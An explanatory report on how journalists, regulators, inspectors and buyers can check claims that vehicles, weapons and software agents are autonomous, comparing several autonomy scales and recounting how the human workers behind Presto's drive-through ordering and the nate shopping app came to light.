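# How outsiders can verify the autonomy of deployed military and commercial systems

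## What does a claim of autonomy assert, and why is it hard to check from outside?

A machine is autonomous if it performs a specified task, under specified conditions, without a human making the decisions in that task. Companies claim autonomy for taxis, robots, software agents and restaurant order-taking systems. Armies claim it for drones and other weapons, and sometimes deny it. Most of the people who have to judge these claims are outsiders, meaning that they lack free access to the system's code, logs, staff and control room. They include reporters, road-safety agencies, investors, air forces looking to buy drones, and rival governments trying to find out what those air forces have bought.

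In August 2023 Presto, which sells voice-ordering software to drive-through restaurants, said that its product "consistently takes over 95% of the orders without any human intervention". Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* later quoted the claim. The percentage means little without details of the task, the conditions, the people involved and the period it covers.

Taking an order at a drive-through might mean only turning speech into text, or it might also include entering the right items in the till, handling a customer who changes the drink halfway through, and working out which voice in the car is ordering. Software can do the transcription while a person does everything after it. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) recommends that diplomats likewise ask which of a weapon's functions are autonomous,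 rather than whether the whole weapon is, because separate pieces of software may steer it, avoid obstacles and pick out possible targets.

Makers also build each system for particular places, weather, speeds and situations, which engineers call its operational design domain. A restaurant chain that saw a 95% rate at a quiet site with a short menu would learn little about how the system would perform in a drive-through lane beside a motorway.

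An intervention rate measures how often people step in per order, mile, hour or mission, so it depends on whose interventions are counted. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the rates that Presto had been giving investors counted only interventions by restaurant staff. The rate also depends on the product version and the period measured. A company may run several versions at once, and a rate from the newest version's best month covers only that version in that month.

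An outsider could test a claim such as "version 3 entered 95% of all orders at these forty restaurants in March, and nobody at any location heard, corrected or approved them."

### Where the people are

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman, an engineer with about thirty years in self-driving safety, sorts the people around driverless taxis and other physical machines into six jobs: operating, supervising, deciding, responding to incidents, standing by and maintaining. Koopman adds that each job can be done on site or remotely.

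A safety monitor is someone in or near a vehicle who watches it and can stop it or take over. A monitor on board is the easiest person to spot, because any passenger's photograph will show them. If the monitor rides in a car following behind, the photograph will show an empty driver's seat. The chase-car supervisor Koopman describes might have a replica steering wheel and brake pedal, or just a stop button.

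In remote driving, or teleoperation, a distant person directly controls the machine's movement. In remote assistance, the person sends advice or approval, and the machine keeps control of its own movement. For example, a car's software might send a picture with a question, such as whether a light is red or green or whether a vehicle is a school bus. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, makes this distinction in the title of its 2026 account of its own remote staff, *Advice, Not Control*.

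Engineers and companies disagree about how much remote assistance weakens a claim of autonomy. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, holds that remote assistants cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the driving itself. Koopman replies that reading a traffic light is part of driving, and that software able to read the light would not have needed help. On the definition above, Koopman has the stronger argument, at least for the moment in question, because a person who decides what colour the light is has made a decision in the task. The frequency of these requests therefore matters a great deal. A car that requests such help once a month is still autonomous for nearly all of its driving, but one that requests it every few minutes is much less so.

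The usual terms for human control of weapons are "human in the loop", where a person must approve each action, and "human on the loop", where a person watches and can stop the machine. A person can give approval with almost no thought. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons as saying that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgment.

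People may also correct a system's output at the end, changing an order before the kitchen starts on it or rewriting a software agent's report before the client reads it. The customer sees only the finished product, and even the supplier of the underlying model may not know that a person changed it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on nearly a million actions by agents that other firms had built on its Claude models. It warns that people may review the work of an agent that looks autonomous in those data at a later stage, which Anthropic cannot observe.

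The evidence that human involvement leaves depends on the person's job. Someone who answers a machine's questions generates a log entry each time. A supervisor, who has to notice trouble unprompted, may watch a screen for eight hours without touching the controls and leave no entry. A system can therefore have an intervention rate of zero even if a person is watching it constantly.

Job titles don't reliably show what a remote worker does. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021) lists a confusing set of labels, including remote operator, teleoperator, remote control operation and remote supervisory control. An outsider who finds "remote operator" in a company filing still has to find out whether that person steers the vehicle.

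### Capability, configuration and use

People who ask whether a system is autonomous may want to know what it can do, how its owner has configured it, or how someone used it on a particular day, and the answers to these questions can differ.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates software agents at the oil company ExxonMobil separately on what they can do and what the company lets them do. It describes a data-engineering agent that was rated highly for capability but that the company deliberately held to a lower level of permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows that a weak agent can also have high autonomy. An agent that can only call a calculator may run all day in the background with nobody watching, while a much more capable one may have to consult its user before every step.

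Configuration varies even within one product. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that new users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so switching off approvals did not mean they had stopped watching. An outsider could not tell from examining the model which sort of session had produced a given piece of code.

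The confusion is more serious with weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. The most cited definition, in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, describes a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. This definition concerns what a system can do, whereas battlefield accusations concern how it was used. In 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) recounts that the head of Turkey's defence-industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology, and both statements can be true.

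Looking at a machine rarely shows whether it is autonomous, because autonomy is mostly software. Enriching uranium requires large arrays of centrifuges, which inspectors can recognise, but an autonomous drone and a remotely operated one may have the same airframe, camera and warhead. Kallenborn notes that the difference may be just a setting. ICRAC (2018), a committee of academics that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, likewise noted that a software switch could remove the wait for a human "go" signal in weapons that find and track targets by themselves.

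Reading the code would help only until it changed, and the physicist Jürgen Altmann points out that an army could upload a different version soon after an inspection. He concludes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that it is virtually impossible to prove in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself, but that secure records could show afterwards that a human had controlled a particular attack.

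Proof that a drone chose its own target on one occasion also proves that it has that capability, at least in those conditions, but proof of the capability does not establish whether the drone or a person chose the target on any particular occasion.

Performance is separate from autonomy. A car may handle a busy junction perfectly because a skilled remote driver is controlling it, and an autonomous car may still block an ambulance. Conn and colleagues give the example of anti-personnel mines, which go off without anyone's decision and need no artificial intelligence. A good result can even be a sign of human help. The SEC found that in January 2022 one Presto executive told another that accuracy could reach "95% or more with humans". Safety statistics can also reflect human help. Tesla (2025), in comments to the California Public Utilities Commission, said that a driver is seven times less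 likely to be in an accident with the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software engaged. That figure describes a driver and a program working together, so an outsider cannot use it to estimate how the program would do alone.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Companies have an incentive to exaggerate autonomy to attract investors and advertise labour savings. The SEC found that before its 2022 stock-market listing, Presto promoted its new AI products and played down the restaurant tablets that brought in most of its revenue. Presto's filings also described a product that eliminated human order-taking. Regulators and lawyers use the term AI-washing for false or misleading claims about the use or abilities of AI in a product or business. Companies can also have reasons to move people out of a vehicle while still relying on them to help operate it. In *Remote Assistants for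 Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman reports the industry's argument for taking safety drivers out of cars because each one requires a full wage per vehicle and looks bad at the next round of fund-raising, while a remote operator might oversee several vehicles.

The law often gives companies a reason to claim less autonomy. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes cars with driver-assistance features that need a human's active control or monitoring, which the industry calls Level 2. In 2025 comments to the state regulator, Tesla argued that taxi firms using such cars should not have to file the quarterly reports required of driverless operators. A few months earlier, a Tesla executive had told investors that the company would launch a "robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area with a person in the driver's seat. The regulator's spokesperson said that Tesla could carry passengers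 there only with a human driver in a "non-autonomous vehicle", according to The Star's *Tesla to roll out human-driven chauffeur service in Bay Area* (2025). The two descriptions need not conflict in law, but they would give an investor and an official quite different ideas of the same cars. In a later filing to the same regulator, Tesla calls its service in Austin, Texas, autonomous and mentions in a footnote that remote operators support it (Tesla, 2026).

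Liability can give a company reason to claim less autonomy or more. If a driver is supposed to be supervising, blame for a crash falls more easily on the driver, so the company gains by describing its software modestly. When the humans involved are its own remote staff, the company gains by attributing more to the software. Koopman says that driverless-taxi companies deny that their remote assistants have any responsibility for safety, a position that helps the companies employ people overseas and resist rules that would treat those people as drivers. Koopman calls this "accountability laundering".

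Diplomacy and public opinion can give governments a motive to understate a weapon's autonomy. Altmann writes that by 2024 more than 100 states had called for a binding international instrument on autonomous weapons. A government whose software had chosen a target would have good reason to say that an officer chose it, even while the manufacturer advertised the software's autonomy to foreign buyers.

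The credibility of a company's statement about autonomy therefore depends partly on its audience. A company that tells shareholders that people do most of the work is making an admission against its financial interest. The same statement deserves less weight when made to a regulator, because it may keep the company out of a stricter legal category.

### What each kind of outsider can obtain

- Journalists and campaigners have public records, customers, former staff and their own observation. In 2021 the advocacy group PlainSite published California records in which an official wrote that a tweet by Elon Musk about full autonomy "does not match engineering reality", citing a Tesla engineer, as Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) reported.
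- Securities regulators can get internal messages and company data, though often late. The SEC's order against Presto came more than three years after the first of the misleading statements.
- Consumer regulators can ask for substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must hold before making a factual claim.
- Safety agencies receive crash reports and, for vehicles in the right legal category, trip data. California's quarterly reports from driverless operators cover trip times, locations and mileage.
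- Legislators can put questions, and companies can decline to answer. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* records that all seven driverless-vehicle companies it wrote to in February 2026 refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.
- Auditors see what their client opens to them. Feng and colleagues propose a standing version of the job, in which an independent body would issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves.
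- Military buyers can test a weapon themselves, and Directive 3000.09 requires checks of hardware and software as well as realistic trials. The public sees much less: Conn and colleagues expect that a developer's detailed record of a weapon's autonomous functions would stay confidential or secret.
- Arms inspectors could look inside a working system if its owner let them. CSET's *AI Verification*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes inspections that cover only the parts that AI must not control, such as those governing the use of force, and leave the rest of the software private.
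- States that recover wreckage may find flight logs, video, radio receivers and chips. Kallenborn regards a drone with no means of receiving remote input as strong evidence of autonomous operation, and the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that the drone lacked autonomous capabilities. The presence of such a chip is inconclusive, and encryption or a self-destruct charge may leave investigators with little to read.

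## Which autonomy scales can an outsider apply?

Engineers, defence officials, diplomats and computer scientists have all written scales of autonomy. A company that calls its taxi "Level 4" is using one of them, the driving levels, which describe what the maker designed the car to do rather than measure what it does. Most of the other scales depend on software, orders or staffing records that outsiders rarely see.

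### The driving levels

The six driving levels come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers call J3016. The engineering association SAE International wrote the current edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). J3016 divides the driving task into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to events, and excludes choosing a destination. It also covers the fallback, which is needed when the software fails or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. Someone or something must then either keep driving or bring the car to a safe stop, for example on the hard shoulder.

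| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
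| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2 the driver supervises constantly and has to catch whatever the software misses. At Level 3 the person can stop watching the road but must respond when the car signals them to take over, or when something obvious breaks, such as a tyre. A Level 4 car has to cope even if the person in the driver's seat is asleep. A Level 5 car would do the same anywhere a typically skilled human could reasonably drive.

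SAE International does not treat its driving automation levels as a ranking. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that handles open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. An outsider therefore learns little from "Level 4" unless the company gives the operating conditions. The levels also apply to features rather than whole vehicles, so one car may have Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 parking.

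The April 2021 edition still appears to be current. ISO publishes an equivalent text. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards institute, lists the successor to the ISO text as a committee draft in a project that began in August 2023.

### Why a road test cannot assign a level

The manufacturer assigns a system's J3016 level, which expresses the design intention. A heading in the document reads "Levels are Assigned, Rather than Measured", and according to SAE International, nobody can specify a set of tests that would conclusively verify a level.

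Suppose a reporter rides in a car for 1,000 miles and the car never needs help. It may be a Level 4 car, or a Level 3 car that met nothing it couldn't handle. The levels differ in whether the designers expected the car or a person to deal with a problem on mile 1,001, and the reporter can't learn that from the ride.

Outsiders also can't determine a car's SAE level from its failures alone, because the level depends on the roles that the design assigns to the person and the software, however well they perform them. SAE International says that a car designed for Level 5 keeps that level even if it meets a road it cannot manage. Likewise, someone who has wrongly fallen asleep in a Level 3 car is still the fallback, the person expected to take over when needed.

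Under this rule, a prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even when a test driver has to supervise it and sometimes take over. SAE International says it is incorrect to classify such a car as Level 2 for that reason alone. A company can therefore put a safety monitor in every car and still describe the software as Level 4 without misusing the standard, though a passenger might reasonably feel misled.

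An empty driver's seat does not prove that a vehicle is Level 4 or 5. Earlier editions of J3016 limited vehicles built for driverless operation to those levels, but the 2021 edition also allows them at Level 3, with a remote person who takes over driving by wireless link when the car requests it.

An outsider can disprove a claimed level more easily than confirm it. SAE International gives the example of a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, which makes it Level 3, not Level 4. Instructions requiring remote staff to take over driving when the software cannot continue would therefore be good evidence against a Level 4 claim. A single video of a remote rescue would be much weaker evidence, because the car might have stopped safely by itself first.

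Regulators can also dispute a level. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that 2016 federal guidance told manufacturers to determine their own levels. The road-safety agency, NHTSA, would review the choices and tell a manufacturer if it disagreed. This gave the public a second opinion on the manufacturer's account of its own design, but not an independent measurement.

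### Who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects and engages the target rather than by numbered levels.

- A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still track them and steer the weapon onto them.
- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated.
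- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its designers have given an operator the means to step in and stop an attack.

A missile that flies itself to a ship chosen by an officer is semi-autonomous under these definitions, although nobody touches the controls after launch.

The wording makes the categories hard to apply from outside. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to engage only those that a person has selected. If investigators prove that a drone hit a truck no operator had selected, the drone may be autonomous, or it may be semi-autonomous and have locked onto the wrong vehicle. To tell which, they would need the software or the design documents.

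A weapon's autonomy can depend as much on its instructions at launch as on its hardware. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) discusses missiles that lock onto a target only after launch. Normally the operator fires such a missile toward the place where it should find the intended target. If the operator widens the search so that the missile may attack any member of a class within an area, it starts to select targets itself. An inspector who took apart an unfired missile might find nothing to show which way it would be used.

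The 2023 text of the Directive still seems to be in force, but it may soon be updated. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new text. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the update as pending and recommends tightening the definitions, because people routinely confuse the existing categories. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, concerned that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit the use of human judgment.

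CSIS favours a bigger change: treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. That would suit modern forces, in which one machine may find a target and another attack it, but it would make an outsider's job harder, because someone holding the wreck of a drone would have only one part of the system to grade.

The department assesses its own weapons and tells the public little about the results. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the Directive.

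### The definition in the UN talks

States have no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The closest thing to one is a draft by the chair of a group of government experts that meets under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The version of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, covers weapons that, together with any linked technology, can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. It excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

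The November 2024 draft used the wording "identify and/or select, and engage", so a weapon needed only one of the first two functions, along with the third, to qualify. The 2026 draft requires all three. Sari points out that fewer weapons qualify when every function is required.

Sari thinks that diplomats have put too much weight on the words joining the functions. In military doctrine, selecting a target means narrowing down a pool of candidates, and people normally do much of this before launch. One example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area looking for radars. People decide that it should attack enemy radars, choose the area and give it a library of hostile signals. The Harpy then finds a particular radar, compares its signal with the library and attacks if they match, with no further human confirmation.

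Whether the Harpy "selects its target" depends on what selection includes. If it includes choosing the kind of target, people and the machine share the work, but if it means only finding a particular radar of that kind, the machine does it alone. Sari concludes that identification and selection are never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, and that a definition should therefore focus on how the operator and the system divide the work.

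States can agree on what a weapon does and still disagree about its category, in which case more evidence about the weapon wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Sari writes that it searches, evaluates threats, tracks and fires without operator input during an engagement. The United Kingdom argued in 2018 that such systems detect targets using parameters that a person has set, but cannot both detect and select them through their own reasoning.

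Sari's approach gives outsiders better questions because they can ask separately who chose the category of target, who set the search area, who matched a particular object to the category and who confirmed the attack. Orders and mission plans would show the category and the area, but the match might appear only in the weapon's own records.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose judging systems by their behaviour instead of by labels such as "fully autonomous". They point out that a munition may attack with human authorisation on one mission and under software control on another. They propose closer oversight for any military system that needs machine learning to function, with the particular risks this brings, and uses it to help decide or advise on lethal force. Their test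 would exclude the original Harpy, which follows simple rules, but include software that only advises a commander.

The proposal avoids arguments about the word "autonomous", but it is not much easier for an outsider to apply, because a drone running a neural network may behave just like one running hand-written rules.

### Several axes, or no levels at all

In the 2000s a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), which rates a robot on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from humans. Independence depends on things like how often operators step in, how much time they spend on the robot and how hard they have to work.

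The axes show differences that a single level hides. If one robot crosses an empty car park without help and another crosses a collapsed building with two corrections from an operator, their scores would differ greatly on environment and somewhat on independence. Most people would find the second robot more impressive, although it needed more help.

ALFUS also relies on performance in a trial, so an outsider who attends the trial can do part of the scoring. The outsider can usually see the terrain and the mission, but may not see the operators' work, because when a person corrects the robot from a tent or another city, its behavior looks like the result of good software. Producing a single overall figure also requires deciding how much each axis should count, so two honest assessors could reach different totals from the same trial.

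The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought levels drew too much attention to the computer and too little to how people and computers work together. Levels also implied that a machine's autonomy stays the same throughout a mission, but a drone may fly to an area by itself, wait while a person chooses a target and then steer itself during the attack.

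The board wanted designers to replace levels with a list of which decisions people make and which the computer makes, allowing for differences between phases of a mission and between ranks in the chain of command. Sari's division of labour is similar, as is Conn and colleagues' advice to diplomats to consider a weapon function by function. The method doesn't produce a single number that a reporter could put in a headline, but it is probably the most useful one for checking a claim, because each entry is a separate statement that evidence could prove wrong.

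### Scales for software agents

Software agents have no steering wheel or target, so Feng, McDonald and Zhang based their 2025 scale on what the user does. It has five levels:

1. As an operator, the user makes the decisions and the agent acts on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user plans and works alongside the agent, and either can take over parts of the job.
3. As a consultant, the user supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
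4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for something risky.
5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but has no other part in the work.

The developer largely chooses an agent's autonomy level by deciding when it stops to consult someone. Feng and colleagues also suggest that evaluators test the level by finding the least user involvement the agent needs to pass a given benchmark. An outsider with an ordinary account could attempt that test.

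Customers can apply this scale more easily than any of the others because they know what they themselves did. But the levels describe the relationship between an agent and its user, so they cannot rule out hidden labour by the supplier's staff. If the supplier secretly hired people to finish the agent's work, the customer would still count as an observer, and the product would appear to be at the top of the scale.

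Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, proposed scoring an agent by reading its orchestration code without running it. This is the code around the language model that gives it tools, passes messages between agents and controls when a person is involved. The scores cover the agent's possible impact, such as the actions open to it, and its oversight, such as whether a human must approve a step. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft.

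Reading an unknown agent's code is cheaper and safer than running the agent on real tasks, and it can reveal an approval step that rarely comes up in testing. Anyone can read an open-source agent's code, but a company selling a closed product would have to grant access. The code can't show whether the person at the approval step reads a request before approving it. It may also leave out any corrections the supplier's staff make afterwards in a separate program.

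### The scales compared

| Scale | What it grades | Who assigns the grade | Evidence needed | Can an outsider obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE International's driving levels | Who drives and who provides the fallback, by design | The manufacturer | Design documents, operating conditions, staff instructions | Rarely in full, though staff instructions can disprove a level |
| U.S. Department of Defense categories | Who selects and engages the target | The department | Software, design intent, launch procedures | Seldom |
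| UN draft of June 2026 | Whether the system identifies, selects and engages without an operator | Nobody yet; each state judges for itself | Capability, and who determined the target in a given attack | Seldom, and mostly after an attack |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues' criteria | Whether machine learning contributes to decisions on lethal force | A future regulator | The software and its role in decisions | Seldom |
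| ALFUS | Mission, environment and independence from humans | Whoever assesses the trial | Trial results and a record of all human input | The first two axes, if invited to the trial |
| Defense Science Board's method | No grade; a list of who decides what in each phase | Designers and commanders | Evidence for each function | For some functions |
| Feng and colleagues' agent levels | The user's role | The developer or an independent certifier | The product and its settings in use | Yes, except for the supplier's hidden staff |
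| Cihon and colleagues' code scores | Possible impact and human oversight | Anyone who can read the code | The orchestration code | Yes for open-source agents, otherwise by permission |

### One taxi on every scale

SAE International holds that a car receiving remote assistance still performs the whole driving task. In an example close to SAE's own, an empty taxi stops for an object in its lane and sends a picture to a distant person, who sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car then drives over the bag by itself.

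On that view the taxi is Level 4, as long as it can reach a safe stop when nobody answers. Koopman's objection to the industry's account of remote assistance applies here too, since J3016 itself lists recognising and classifying objects as part of driving. SAE International also avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help. It would call a system that relies on such help for important functions "cooperative". A company could therefore correctly describe this taxi as Level 4 but not as autonomous.

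Now give the distant person a steering wheel. The level may stay the same or fall, depending on when the person is supposed to use it:

- If the car always stops safely first, and the person then drives it out of the way, it remains Level 4. The stretch with the person driving does not count as automated driving.
- If the design relies on the person to take over when the software cannot continue, it is Level 3.
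- If the person must watch throughout and brake for hazards that the software misses, it is Level 2, unless the company can show that this is a test of a car designed for Level 4.

A photograph of the steering wheel in the control room would be consistent with all of these arrangements. Even cutting the connection might not distinguish Level 3 from Level 4, because a Level 4 car may stop where it is if that is the safest choice, and makers can program a Level 3 car to stop in its lane when nobody responds.

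The weapons definitions don't cover an unarmed taxi, but they would cover a drone with the same arrangement, such as one that attacks vehicles matching a profile and sends a picture to an operator only when the match is doubtful. The Directive would class this drone as autonomous because it selects and engages the clear matches without the operator. Adding a joystick would not by itself change that. If the operator could use the joystick to stop attacks in time, the drone would be operator-supervised, which is still a kind of autonomous weapon. To make it semi-autonomous, its designers would have to prevent it from attacking anything the operator had not selected.

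The drone's classification is less stable under the UN draft. The drone has the capability the draft describes, but the draft excludes cases in which people determine the specific target. On a literal reading, the draft would cover the drone when it attacked a clear match, but not when the operator looked at a doubtful picture and chose the truck. The joystick matters only if the operator uses it to choose what to hit. An outsider would need evidence about each attack, because examining the drone could not settle every case.

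Under Simmons-Edler and colleagues' criteria, the drone qualifies for closer oversight if it needs machine learning to match vehicles to the profile, whether or not a human is in control.

On ALFUS, the taxi's independence score falls each time it needs advice, and falls further if the person drives it for ten minutes. Its scores for mission and environment stay the same. An unused steering wheel should lower the independence score only a little, although an assessor might count the wages and attention of a qualified driver on standby. An assessor using the Defense Science Board's method would give no grade in either case, but would list the person as deciding what the object was and, once a steering wheel was available, as steering in the situations the company specified.

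A taxi's level on the agent scale depends on who counts as the user. The passenger is an observer, whether or not a remote worker can steer the car. If the remote worker is the user, giving occasional advice makes that person an approver, while being able to take over the driving and hand it back makes them closer to a collaborator. A company could therefore truthfully place the same taxi at the top of the scale or near the bottom.

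An inspector scoring the taxi's code would find the function that sends the picture and waits for a reply. If the steering wheel were added, the code would also include a channel for direct commands, and the oversight score should show more human control. But the inspector could not tell from the code how often anyone had used that channel.

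## How were the human workers behind Presto and nate exposed?

US authorities say that Presto, the drive-through company, and nate, a shopping app, told investors that software was doing work that people in the Philippines and elsewhere did by hand. Presto settled with the SEC in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, has pleaded not guilty to fraud, so the government's claims about nate are still allegations.

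### What Presto's order-takers did

At a restaurant using Presto's own software, a customer spoke into the drive-through microphone, and speech recognition turned the order into text for a human agent in the Philippines, India or another distant site. The agent entered the order into the restaurant's system, and the software converted the confirmation into audio for the customer. The SEC found that Presto had designed this version of the software to rely on the agents and that the software could not process an order without them.

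A reporter who ordered at a Presto drive-through would have learned very little about whether people were involved. The voice was synthetic, and the order was probably right because a person had entered it. Presto later told investors that its human agents fitted in so well that diners were unaware of them.

Presto used one product name, Presto Voice, for three different systems.

| System | In use | Orders that off-site agents entered |
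|---|---|---|
| Technology from another company, Hi Auto | From at least November 2021 | Unknown, though people gave some support |
| Presto's first version of its own | From September 2022 | 100% |
| Presto's more advanced version | In a pilot from June 2023 | About 70% |

Hi Auto's system ran at the restaurants of Presto's largest voice customer. Presto executives understood that people supported the system to some extent, but the SEC found that the company did not know in detail how much. Presto nevertheless told investors that the system completed 95% to 99% of orders automatically at those restaurants. Presto was itself in an outsider's position, because the figures came from Hi Auto and Presto had not checked them independently.

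### How a rate of 95% could describe no automation at all

In January 2023 Presto told investors that Presto Voice had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Presto used that term interchangeably with "automated order completion". Both measured the share of orders completed without help from restaurant staff, so an order counted as automated even if an agent in Manila had typed all of it.

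Suppose a restaurant using Presto's first version takes 1,000 orders. Off-site agents enter all 1,000, and restaurant staff have to step in on 50.

- Presto's rate: (1,000 − 50) ÷ 1,000 = 95%
- The rate with no human involved: (1,000 − 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0%

Both calculations divide by the same 1,000 orders, so an investor who asked about the sample size, or whether Presto had left out difficult orders, would have found nothing wrong. The investor would have learned more by asking whose interventions Presto had subtracted.

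The more advanced version does better, but by much less than a reader would expect from a rate of 95%. If agents enter 700 of 1,000 orders and restaurant staff step in on 50, between 250 and 300 orders reach the kitchen without human help, depending on how many of the 50 were among the agents' 700.

A restaurant owner might reasonably want the staff-only rate, since it shows how often a cook has to stop and put on a headset. An investor needs the rate that also counts the agents' interventions. Presto had to pay the agents and expected that cost to rise as it added restaurants, whereas the cost of software that took orders alone would rise little. The staff-only rate can also improve when people do more of the work. If Presto hired more and better agents, they would catch more mistakes before a cook had to, and the "non-intervention" rate would go up.

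### How Presto's wording changed

In October 2022 a senior Presto executive told colleagues not to use the phrase "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, the month of the investor presentation, another executive objected that Presto was advertising 95% accuracy without disclosing that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Presto kept the claim about eliminating human order-taking in its filings until May 2023.

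People outside the company discovered less, even when they were paid to study it. An analyst who covered the shares assumed the published rates counted any human intervention, and did not learn otherwise until a filing in November 2023. An asset manager who had studied the company in December 2022 complained that investors had to discover for themselves that it had only one commercial deployment of Presto Voice. In August 2023, employees of an investment bank asked whether another company was supplying the underlying AI. Presto's filings mentioned the supplier, and the employees had noticed gaps in that account, but the filings gave them no comparable reason to ask about the human agents.

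The SEC notified Presto in July 2023 that it was under investigation. Presto was still advertising its 95% rate in August, so the inquiry did not immediately make the company more careful. The corrections then came in three filings:

- On 11 October 2023 Presto disclosed that off-site human agents "enter, review, validate and correct orders". It gave no figure for how often.
- On 17 November it disclosed that over 70% of orders required an agent's intervention.
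- On 14 December it explained that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants piloting the most advanced version. At the large majority of restaurants with Presto's own technology, agents were involved in every order.

The November filing was much more candid than anything before it, and it still misled people. A careful reader would have concluded that the software handled nearly a third of orders by itself. Press reports that compared the new filings with Presto's old marketing gave the public that impression. If the pilot covered a tenth of the restaurants, and all of them were equally busy, the true share across Presto's own technology would have been at most 3%. (The tenth is an assumption for illustration, as Presto said only that the pilot sites were few.)

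Presto also disclosed in December that its non-intervention rate averaged 85% across the restaurants using its own technology, and reached 95% only at some of them. The 95% figure was therefore too high for most sites, even by the company's own generous definition.

In 2024 Presto announced that it was testing Presto Voice with Pure AI, a version with no off-site workers that would hand an order to restaurant staff if it got stuck. Restaurant Dive noted that as recently as February the company had reported human intervention in at least 70% of orders, even with its most advanced version. Presto did not respond when the publication asked how it had improved so much. The claim may have been true. If so, the old rate, which counted only interventions by restaurant staff, would have become an accurate measure of autonomy, because no one else would have been intervening. But outsiders could not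 have used that rate to confirm that the off-site workers were gone.

### What prosecutors allege about nate

Nate charged shoppers $1 to complete the checkout on retailers' websites. A shopper who found a pair of trainers could press one button in the app, and nate's AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the purchase. In April 2025, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced an indictment alleging that the app's real automation rate was effectively zero and that Saniger used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre to make the purchases by hand.

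In a parallel civil complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that Saniger raised more than $42 million from investors between 2019 and 2022. It cites a Slack message from 11 June 2021 in which an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate completed a funding round of about $34 million that month, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

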